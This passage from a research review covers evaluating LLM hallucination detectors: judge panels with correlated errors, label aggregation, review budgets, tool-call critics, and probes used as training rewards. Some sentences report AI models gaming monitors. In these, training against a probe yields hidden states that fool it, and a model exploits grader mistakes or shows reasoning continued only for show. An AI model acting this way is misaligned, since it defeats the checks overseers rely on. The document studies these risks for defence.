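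Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges loses in this way. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

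n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. For nine judges this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Two judges with the same correlation are worth about 1.4 votes, so a second judge would add less than half of an independent opinion.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. The pairs' shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed on them, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent judges. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

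Errors about unfamiliar names appear most clearly in work on citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries, some real and some hallucinated. An audit against live databases found that some entries labelled as hallucinated were real papers, and the researchers corrected the labels. Three language models also rated a set of entries. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.24. Their majority vote was right on 78 of 80 hallucinated entries but on only 17 of the 52 real papers that the audit had recovered.

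For the other 35 papers, the majority would have repeated the error that the audit corrected. With the original labels, the majority would have appeared right on 113 of the 132 entries (86%), but with the corrected labels it was right on 95 (72%). The 52 papers are not a typical sample, because the benchmark had mislabelled all of them. But the result shows that raters can disagree often and still share an error, so a low kappa between judges does not guarantee that their mistakes are independent.

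Unfamiliarity is a likely cause. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 99% of real papers from 2025, which is after its training data ends. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends 11 months later, flagged 57%. These models had no search tools, but search does not necessarily solve the problem. On the main benchmark, letting GPT-5.1 make up to five database lookups per entry raised the share of hallucinated entries it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of real ones it flagged from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found no match. A judge that searches the web for an obscure person could make the same mistake, and a marker that rises on unfamiliar names would agree with it.

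A label may still be right when several models agree on a different answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer, but not the official one. A GPT-5.4 judge with access to authoritative sources found the official answer correct in 65% of about 1,000 such cases and wrong in 24%. Most of the rest were uncertain. The judge was itself a language model, although the people who validated the process agreed with each other on 94% of the cases they labelled.

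A consensus label can be more reliable when more models agree on it. In *CausalVerify* (2026), a person labelled the statistical method used in 25 research papers, and these labels were compared with the consensus of four language models. The two labels matched for all nine papers where at least three models agreed, but for only nine of the 16 where the most popular label had two votes. Because the first group had only nine papers, the true match rate under strong consensus could be as low as two thirds.

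These studies mostly compare language models with each other, whereas Chakrabarti compares a judge with a marker. The marker comes from the probabilities of two Qwen models, and the judge is Claude with a search engine. Their errors are more likely to be independent than those of two judges that follow the same instructions, because they have less in common. But their errors could still be related, since an obscure subject can both increase the gap between the two models and leave the search engine with few results. Nobody has measured how often this happens in Chakrabarti's data.

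### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Medical researchers have developed methods for assessing a diagnostic test when there is no perfect test to compare it with. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) cites this research in its work on language-model judges. The methods can estimate error rates from agreement alone, but they need more information than one marker and one judge provide on a single set of claims.

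The middle row of the table on shared errors shows why. The marker and the judge both flag 176 of the 1,000 claims. The judge alone flags 144, the marker alone flags 104, and neither flags 576. Because the four counts must add up to 1,000, only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the share of claims that are fabricated, and two error rates each for the marker and the judge.

Very different explanations therefore fit the counts exactly. If the judge is perfect, there were 320 fabrications, and the marker caught 55% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of sound claims. If the marker is perfect, there were 280 fabrications, and the judge rejected 63% of them along with 20% of sound claims. The counts actually came from a case with 200 fabrications, in which the marker and the judge made some of the same errors.

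The statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second group of items can solve the problem. Two groups give six independent numbers. If each test's error rates are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns: the four error rates and the share of positive cases in each group. The groups must differ in that share, and the two tests' errors must be conditionally independent within each group. The estimates use all six numbers, so none is left for checking the assumptions.

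These assumptions are hard to satisfy here. Claims by Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B contain different shares of fabrications, but the marker's error rates probably differ between the two models, because the gaps it relies on are much larger in the smaller one. Splitting the claims by whether they are about famous or obscure people would also produce different shares, but the judge is likely to make more mistakes about obscure people.

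With three or more raters, a single group is enough. Dawid and Skene described the standard method in 1979, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to a panel of language-model judges. The method starts by using the share of judges that voted for each verdict as provisional labels. From these it estimates how common each verdict is and how often each judge makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

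*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains when repeated yes-or-no ratings from one model can reveal its error rates. Its first method needs at least three conditionally independent ratings of each item, and the model must accept positive items more often than negative ones. Running the same judge three times produces three ratings, but they may not be independent, because the judge may misread the same page each time. The paper therefore develops a second method that allows an item's ratings to be correlated.

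Dawid and Skene's method can go badly wrong when raters share errors, because it finds the hidden division of items that best explains why the raters agree. If they all reject rare names, that division is partly between rare and common names. Unanimous mistakes are especially hard to detect. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that a measure based on how evenly the votes split is zero for any unanimous panel, even when the panel is wrong.

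The independent model also overstates the evidence from a joint alarm. In the example with 200 fabrications, the judge rejects fabrications at four times the rate of sound claims, and the marker flags them at three times the rate. If the two alarms were independent, together they would raise the odds of fabrication from 1:4 to 3:1, a 75% chance. In the middle row of the table, 55% of the claims that set off both alarms are fabrications. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) presents an independent model of this kind, with separate error rates for positive and negative items, as well as models that let the judges' verdicts depend on each other.

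Kohli tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining votes could compensate for correlation among a panel's judges. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights. On the main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple majority vote.

The second judge that Chakrabarti proposes would bring the number of signals to three. But if both judges searched the web and shared mistakes, the method would tend to treat their agreement as correct and count the marker's disagreement as error. A marker that works in a different way could be a more useful third rater than another judge, but someone would have to test its independence first.

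Agreement can still help decide which judges deserve closer attention. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges of an AI tutor for dental hygiene students. They kept a judge for the next stage if its scores resembled those of established judges. They present this screening as a way to save experts' time, not as validation, because judges with the same bias can agree and still be wrong. They leave validation to a later stage, not yet carried out, in which experts will grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores. Chakrabarti's AUROC could reasonably be used for the same kind of screening.

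### What a check by people would show

The moderate AUROC has at least four explanations. The judge may be accurate and the marker only moderately good, which is the corroboration Chakrabarti has in mind. The labels may be noisy, which would make the marker look worse than it is. The marker and the judge may share errors. Or they may measure different properties, and both may be right.

The last possibility is that the marker and the judge disagree even though each has done its own task correctly. Suppose a model gives 2001 and 2002 similar probabilities as the year of Kalai's doctorate and happens to write 2001. The marker is high because the model was guessing, and the judge accepts the claim because it is true. Conversely, a model may have learned a true detail from a page that the judge's search doesn't find. The marker is then low, and the judge labels the claim unsupported. Valjakka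 and colleagues showed that even two judges can differ in this way, when one labels what is missing from the reference and the other labels what is untrue.

People can tell these explanations apart by checking claims from all four combinations of marker and judge. The table uses the counts from the previous example, so every row fits the same observed AUROC of 0.70. The percentages are the shares of claims that people would find false.

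| Explanation | Marker high, judge rejects (176) | Marker high, judge accepts (104) | Marker low, judge rejects (144) | Marker low, judge accepts (576) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Noisy labels | 96% | 57% | 37% | 3% |
| Shared errors | 55% | 23% | 44% | 3% |
| Different properties | All lack support, but some are true | All have support | All lack support, but some are true | All have support |

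The noisy-label row shows one of many possible cases. It assumes that there are 300 fabrications and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the marker's. The judge rejects 74% of fabrications and 14% of sound claims. The marker flags 76% of fabrications and 7% of sound claims, so its true AUROC is 0.84.

If the judge is accurate, people side with it regardless of the marker's score. If the judge's labels are noisy, people often overrule it where it disagrees with the marker, but seldom where the two agree. Shared errors show up in the first column, where both signals flag many claims that turn out to be true. Both could also miss the same fabrications, such as a popular misconception that many websites repeat, and the last column would then contain more false claims than it does here.

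A check limited to disagreements would therefore miss the most worrying explanation. The HaluEval audit had this weakness, since its reviewer looked mainly at disagreements. Fifty claims from each combination would be enough to distinguish 55% from 96% in the first column, because the margin of error on the lower figure is about 14 percentage points. The last column would need a larger sample because it contains more than half of all claims, so even a small percentage there can amount to many fabrications. Researchers would then weight each result by the number of claims in its combination to estimate the judge's overall error rates and the marker's true AUROC.

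The reviewers should not see the marker's score or the judge's label. They also need better evidence than the judge had, because a person who reads the same misleading search results may repeat its mistake. For each claim, they should decide both whether the available evidence supports it and whether it is true. Without both answers, the judge would seem wrong when it flagged a true claim that lacks support, and it would be hard to tell whether the marker and the judge measure different properties or share errors.

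Some claims will have no clear answer to either question. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) labelled LLaMA-2-7B's answers in two ways. One method looked for the reference answer in the model's answer and, if it was absent, measured how similar the two were in meaning. The other used a Mistral-7B judge that also saw the source passage. Where the labels differed, the answers were typically borderline, such as those that were only partly supported, paraphrased the reference, or were close in meaning without being fully supported. The model's hidden states also varied more on these answers, which Salehmohamed and colleagues interpret as a sign of real ambiguity.

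The study compared two labelling methods, so it doesn't show that the claims on which a marker and a judge disagree are also borderline. Some of the disagreements in the study were probably errors by the simpler method, which can reject a correct paraphrase. But the finding is a good reason to let reviewers mark a claim as borderline and to have two of them label it independently. If the reviewers also disagree on most of the disputed claims, a better marker or judge would do little to raise the AUROC until the researchers define "unsupported" more precisely.

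## What a moderately accurate marker can be used for

A marker that can't confirm a judge's labels may still help people decide which claims to check. For example, Chakrabarti's over-commitment state in Qwen3-8B contains 44% of the unsupported tokens and 26% of the supported ones. Suppose that the same rates apply to whole claims, that the judge's labels are correct, and that 30% of claims are fabrications. Out of 1,000 claims, the marker would flag 132 of the 300 fabrications and 182 of the 700 sound claims. A flag would therefore raise the chance that a claim is a fabrication from 30% to 42%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to just under 25%. If only 5% of claims were fabrications, a flag would raise the chance to only 8%.

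This marker is usually too weak to justify deleting the claims it flags. Deleting them all would remove more sound claims than fabrications and still leave 168 fabrications in the text. It makes sense only if a fabrication does at least 1.4 times as much harm as the loss of a sound claim. Above 3.1 times, deleting the unflagged claims makes sense too, so the flag affects the decision only between those two values. Flags are more useful for choosing which claims to review, because a false alarm then only takes up the reviewer's time. A reviewer who checks flagged claims finds 40% more fabrications per claim checked than one who checks claims at random.

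### Ordering a review queue

A graded score is more useful than a single flag because reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, relate AUROC to recall, the share of errors that such a review catches. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, then

average recall over all review budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

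If reviewers check answers starting with the most suspect, they catch an error when their budget is large enough to reach it. Averaged over all budgets from 0% to 100% of the answers, the chance of catching it equals the share of answers ranked below it. On average, an error ranks above half of the other errors and above a share of the correct answers equal to the AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.70 and 20% errors, average recall is therefore 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.66, compared with 0.50 for a random order and 0.90 for a perfect one.

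This average weights a budget of 80% as heavily as one of 5%, although few organisations could review 80% of their output. The next table uses the bell-curve model to show how the same marker performs at particular budgets. The last column follows from a second identity in the paper, that the error rate among unreviewed answers is π(1 − recall)/(1 − budget).

| Share reviewed | Fabrications caught | Fabrications among reviewed claims | Fabrications among the rest |
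|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 51% | 18% |
| 20% | 39% | 39% | 15% |
| 50% | 73% | 29% | 11% |

When a reviewer uses the marker to choose which 5% of claims to check, half of the checked claims are fabrications, compared with a fifth in a random sample. But the fabrication rate among the unchecked claims falls only from 20% to 18%. A marker of this strength helps reviewers find more fabrications for the same amount of checking, but it doesn't make the unreviewed output safe.

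Gulati and Wunder also measured how much a probe could improve a small review. Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each model then read its own solution and judged whether it was correct. Each solution received two scores. The first was the probability the model gave to "yes" relative to "no" when judging the solution. The second came from a probe that read 32 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) at the point where the model gave its verdict. They trained the probe on thousands of solutions labelled by comparison with reference answers.

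| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | AUROC, verdict | AUROC, probe | Errors caught at 5% review, verdict | Errors caught at 5% review, probe | Most that a 5% review could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% | 27% |
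| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The probe caught more errors than the verdict in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The gains on MATH were small partly because of the limit shown in the last column. Nearly half of Llama's MATH answers were wrong, so a 5% review could catch at most a tenth of them, and the probe reached that limit. AUROC is a poor predictor of how many errors a small review will catch. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was slightly lower than the verdict's, though within the margin of error, yet the probe caught 9 percentage points more of the errors. On GSM8K, the probe's advantage had disappeared for Gemma and Qwen by a budget of 20%.

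The same scores can be used to choose which questions get more computation. Gulati and Wunder sent the lowest-ranked 10% of GSM8K questions back to the model for five new solutions and a majority vote. Compared with choosing the questions at random, the probe raised Llama's overall accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and Gemma's by 0.9. It beat the verdict score only for Llama, whose verdicts were less accurate. A probe for errors is also imperfectly suited to this task, because voting doesn't correct every wrong answer and makes some correct ones wrong. Voting on every question corrected 120 of Llama's wrong answers and made 28 of its correct answers wrong.

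The gains did not carry over to the other dataset. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.27 lower than a probe trained on that other dataset, and in five of six cases it did worse than the model's own verdict. Seven surface features, such as the number of digits in a solution, lost at most 0.03. The two set-ups also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change of dataset may not be the only cause of the probe's losses.

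These results cover wrong answers to mathematics problems, not invented facts. The probe read a separate judging pass, so it may track the model's confidence in its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Only the probe was trained on labels, an advantage that trained probes also had in OpenHalDet.

### Adding a marker to a judge

If a judge is already available, a marker can still help if it catches errors that the judge misses. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts false answers by whether the model repeats the answer when sampled again and whether it gives the answer's tokens high probability. Each combination suggests which methods could detect the error.

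| | Answer changes between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Repeated sampling, judge | Judge only |
| Low token probability | Repeated sampling, token probability, judge | Token probability, judge |

A judge with perfect knowledge could detect all four kinds of error, so a token-probability marker helps only with errors that the actual judge misses, and only when the generating model assigned low probability to the tokens it produced. The marker is least likely to help with a popular misconception that both the judge and the generating model have learned.

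Chauhan tested this scheme on 500 questions from each of four datasets, with answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The answers mostly fell where the scheme predicts. For instance, 87% of Llama's answers about popular entities were consistent and had high probability, compared with 13% of its answers about rare ones. This supports the scheme less than it appears to, because the counts include correct answers, and models tend to be right more often about popular entities.

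The results of combining scores are more useful. Chauhan chose the best judge and the best token-probability score on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Adding the token-probability score raised the judge's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.06 on TriviaQA and PopQA, but lowered it by about 0.03 on HaluEval. Each figure is based on only 250 answers and has a wide margin of error, but within each dataset the direction was the same for all three models.

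The bell-curve model can explain why an extra signal sometimes hurts. Suppose a judge's graded score has an AUROC of 0.85 and a marker's has 0.70, which correspond to separations of 1.47 and 0.74 standard deviations. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted combination has a separation of √(1.47² + 0.74²) = 1.64, or an AUROC of 0.88. If their scores have a correlation of r among fabrications and also among sound claims, the best weight for the marker is proportional to

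0.74 − 1.47r

This reaches zero when r is about 0.5, where the marker adds nothing. A simple average of the two standardised scores would then have an AUROC of 0.82, worse than the judge alone. Combining a marker with a judge therefore requires labels from a third source, both to set the weights and to test whether the combination is an improvement.

The marker could instead decide which claims go to the judge. According to the budget table, sending only the riskier half would halve the bill, but 27% of fabrications would go unchecked. That miss rate may be acceptable for a first draft but not for medical advice.

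Neither a judge nor a marker helps much with questions that have no answer. On 500 such questions, Chauhan counted 88% to 93% of each model's responses as fabrications. Chauhan graded them by looking for set phrases such as "I don't know", so the count probably includes some reasonable replies. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores did worse than guessing, and a probe on an early layer of Llama-3-8B reached only 0.63. Chauhan recommends screening out unanswerable questions before scoring.

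### Stopping an agent before it acts

A flag can also interrupt a model before it acts. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studies agents that call software tools, for example to book a flight. The detector looks for details that the agent put in a tool call but the user never gave, such as a travel date. This detector, the "Latent Critic", is a small trained adapter that processes the same tokens as the unchanged base model. When the model finishes writing a tool call, the adapter outputs a short verdict that names the unsupported detail.

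Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compared the critic with an external judge, a separate model of about the same size that read only the text. They trained both on the same 16,000 labelled examples. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the AUROC was 0.966 for the critic, 0.915 for the judge and 0.782 for an ordinary linear probe. With false alarms limited to 1% of sound calls, the critic caught 39% of the unsupported calls and the judge caught 28%.

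Since answer length can produce spurious agreement, they also compared the detectors on calls of similar length.

| Length of tool call (characters) | Latent Critic | External judge |
|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 0.966 ± 0.018 | 0.894 ± 0.042 |
| 90–127 | 0.965 ± 0.023 | 0.926 ± 0.029 |
| 128–173 | 0.980 ± 0.016 | 0.968 ± 0.019 |
| 174–853 | 0.955 ± 0.025 | 0.903 ± 0.040 |
| 292 or more | 0.865 ± 0.080 | 0.803 ± 0.106 |

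The critic scored higher than the judge at every length, so length alone doesn't explain its overall lead. Its lead within each group is uncertain, because it is tiny for calls of 128 to 173 characters and the longest group has only 31 calls. The overall lead was also smaller with a second agent, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, where the critic scored 0.926 and the judge 0.903. Both scores dropped to about 0.64 when that agent used unfamiliar tools.

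A flag is more useful when it prompts the agent to ask the user a question than when it only stops the agent. In the experiment, blocking flagged calls with a generic error message raised the share of executed details that were correct from 50% to 66%, but lowered the share of required details that the agent supplied from 55% to 42%. When the message named the unsupported detail, 70% of executed details were correct and the agent supplied 54% of the required details. It also recovered from 37% of blocked calls, compared with 24% after the generic message.

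These results apply to fabrication only in a limited sense, since everything needed to check a tool call is in the conversation, whereas a biography has to be checked against the world. The critic is also far more accurate than the markers whose AUROC is near 0.70, because it was trained on thousands of labels. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did not compare it with a much larger judge.

### Probes as a training reward

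Developers can also use a marker during training, by rewarding the model for answers that score as low risk. A moderately accurate marker can work here because training averages over many answers, so random errors in the reward tend to cancel out, though consistent errors don't. For example, if low entropy earned a reward, the model could raise its reward by becoming more confident in false answers.

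Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used a marker of about this strength. It reads attention heads and had an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out answers from TruthfulQA. The researchers kept it fixed and trained a system that answers questions from documents with the reward

R = α × (overlap with the reference answer) − λ × (risk score)

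On RAGTruth, 21% of the Qwen3-8B system's answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the strongest competing system. The reductions for two Llama systems were 6 and 3 percentage points. These comparisons involve different systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the marker. When the researchers removed only the marker from the Qwen3-8B system, its average score for recall and accuracy fell by 3.3 points, which suggests that the marker helped.

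*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to long factual answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled the claims, and the researchers trained probes on those labels. When one probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes then grade any retraction or correction, and that grade forms part of the reward.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly through using the probes while the model was writing. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer made the rest of the text more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points. The retractions and corrections themselves accounted for another 13, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims. When the retractions and corrections were not inserted, the reduction was 31%, about the same as for the untrained model with the detection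 probes and inserted corrections. The trained model made as many claims as before when nothing was inserted, so it had not simply become less informative.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe useless if the model learns to produce hidden states that score well without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. After training, the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they used hidden states from the original model or the trained one, although this test covered only one training run. It is less clear whether training made the detection probe less accurate. Its AUROC was 0.94 before training. On the trained model, 85% of its alarms were correct and it caught 56% of hallucinations. These results aren't directly comparable because they use different measures and the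 later test used less exact claim boundaries. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand, but a model that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would still appear to have improved.

Results for other behaviours are mixed. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when its score affected only which outputs were rewarded, but degraded when training could also adjust the hidden states directly to lower the score. In *Drop the Act* (2026), a probe that detects reasoning continued only for show kept a perfect AUROC throughout training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning carried information about the truth afterwards, even in models that had come to give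 the same verdict every time.

Probes can also deteriorate when they play no part in the reward. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting prevented about half of the loss.

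### Deployment and cost

There is much less evidence from deployed systems than from experiments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, followed by an analysis of overly aggressive actions by the model. This is evidence that such monitoring is practical, but not that it catches fabricated facts.

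The main advantages of internal markers are speed and price. In one test by Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, their critic added 58 milliseconds to a tool call, compared with 884 milliseconds for the external judge and over 12 seconds for semantic entropy with ten samples. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. These figures don't include the cost of labelling the examples used to train the probes.

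Reading a model's hidden states requires its weights, and access to token probabilities varies by provider. Chauhan notes that Anthropic's interface returns no token probabilities for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI's and Google's return them for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Interfaces that return probabilities may do so only for the most probable tokens. Gulati and Wunder mention a commercial limit of 20 tokens, but Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence uses the top 100.

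Using a reference model requires extra computation. The arithmetic needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Qwen3-14B needs about 1.75 times as much arithmetic to read an answer as Qwen3-8B needed to write it, and 23 times as much as Qwen3-0.6B. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process many tokens at once, but anyone who can run the larger model could have it write the answer instead. Chakrabarti's judge accepted a far larger share of the 14B model's claims than of the 0.6B model's, so having the 14B model answer would probably help more than flagging the 0.6B model's errors.

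Developers also need new labels for every marker when the model, the type of question or the generation settings change. With 500 newly labelled claims, 100 of them fabrications, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.70 is about 0.06. That margin is small enough to detect a drop as large as the one on coding tasks, but not the smallest losses that Gulati and Wunder saw between datasets. The labels have to come from a trustworthy judge, so a marker can reduce how often developers need one but can't replace it entirely.
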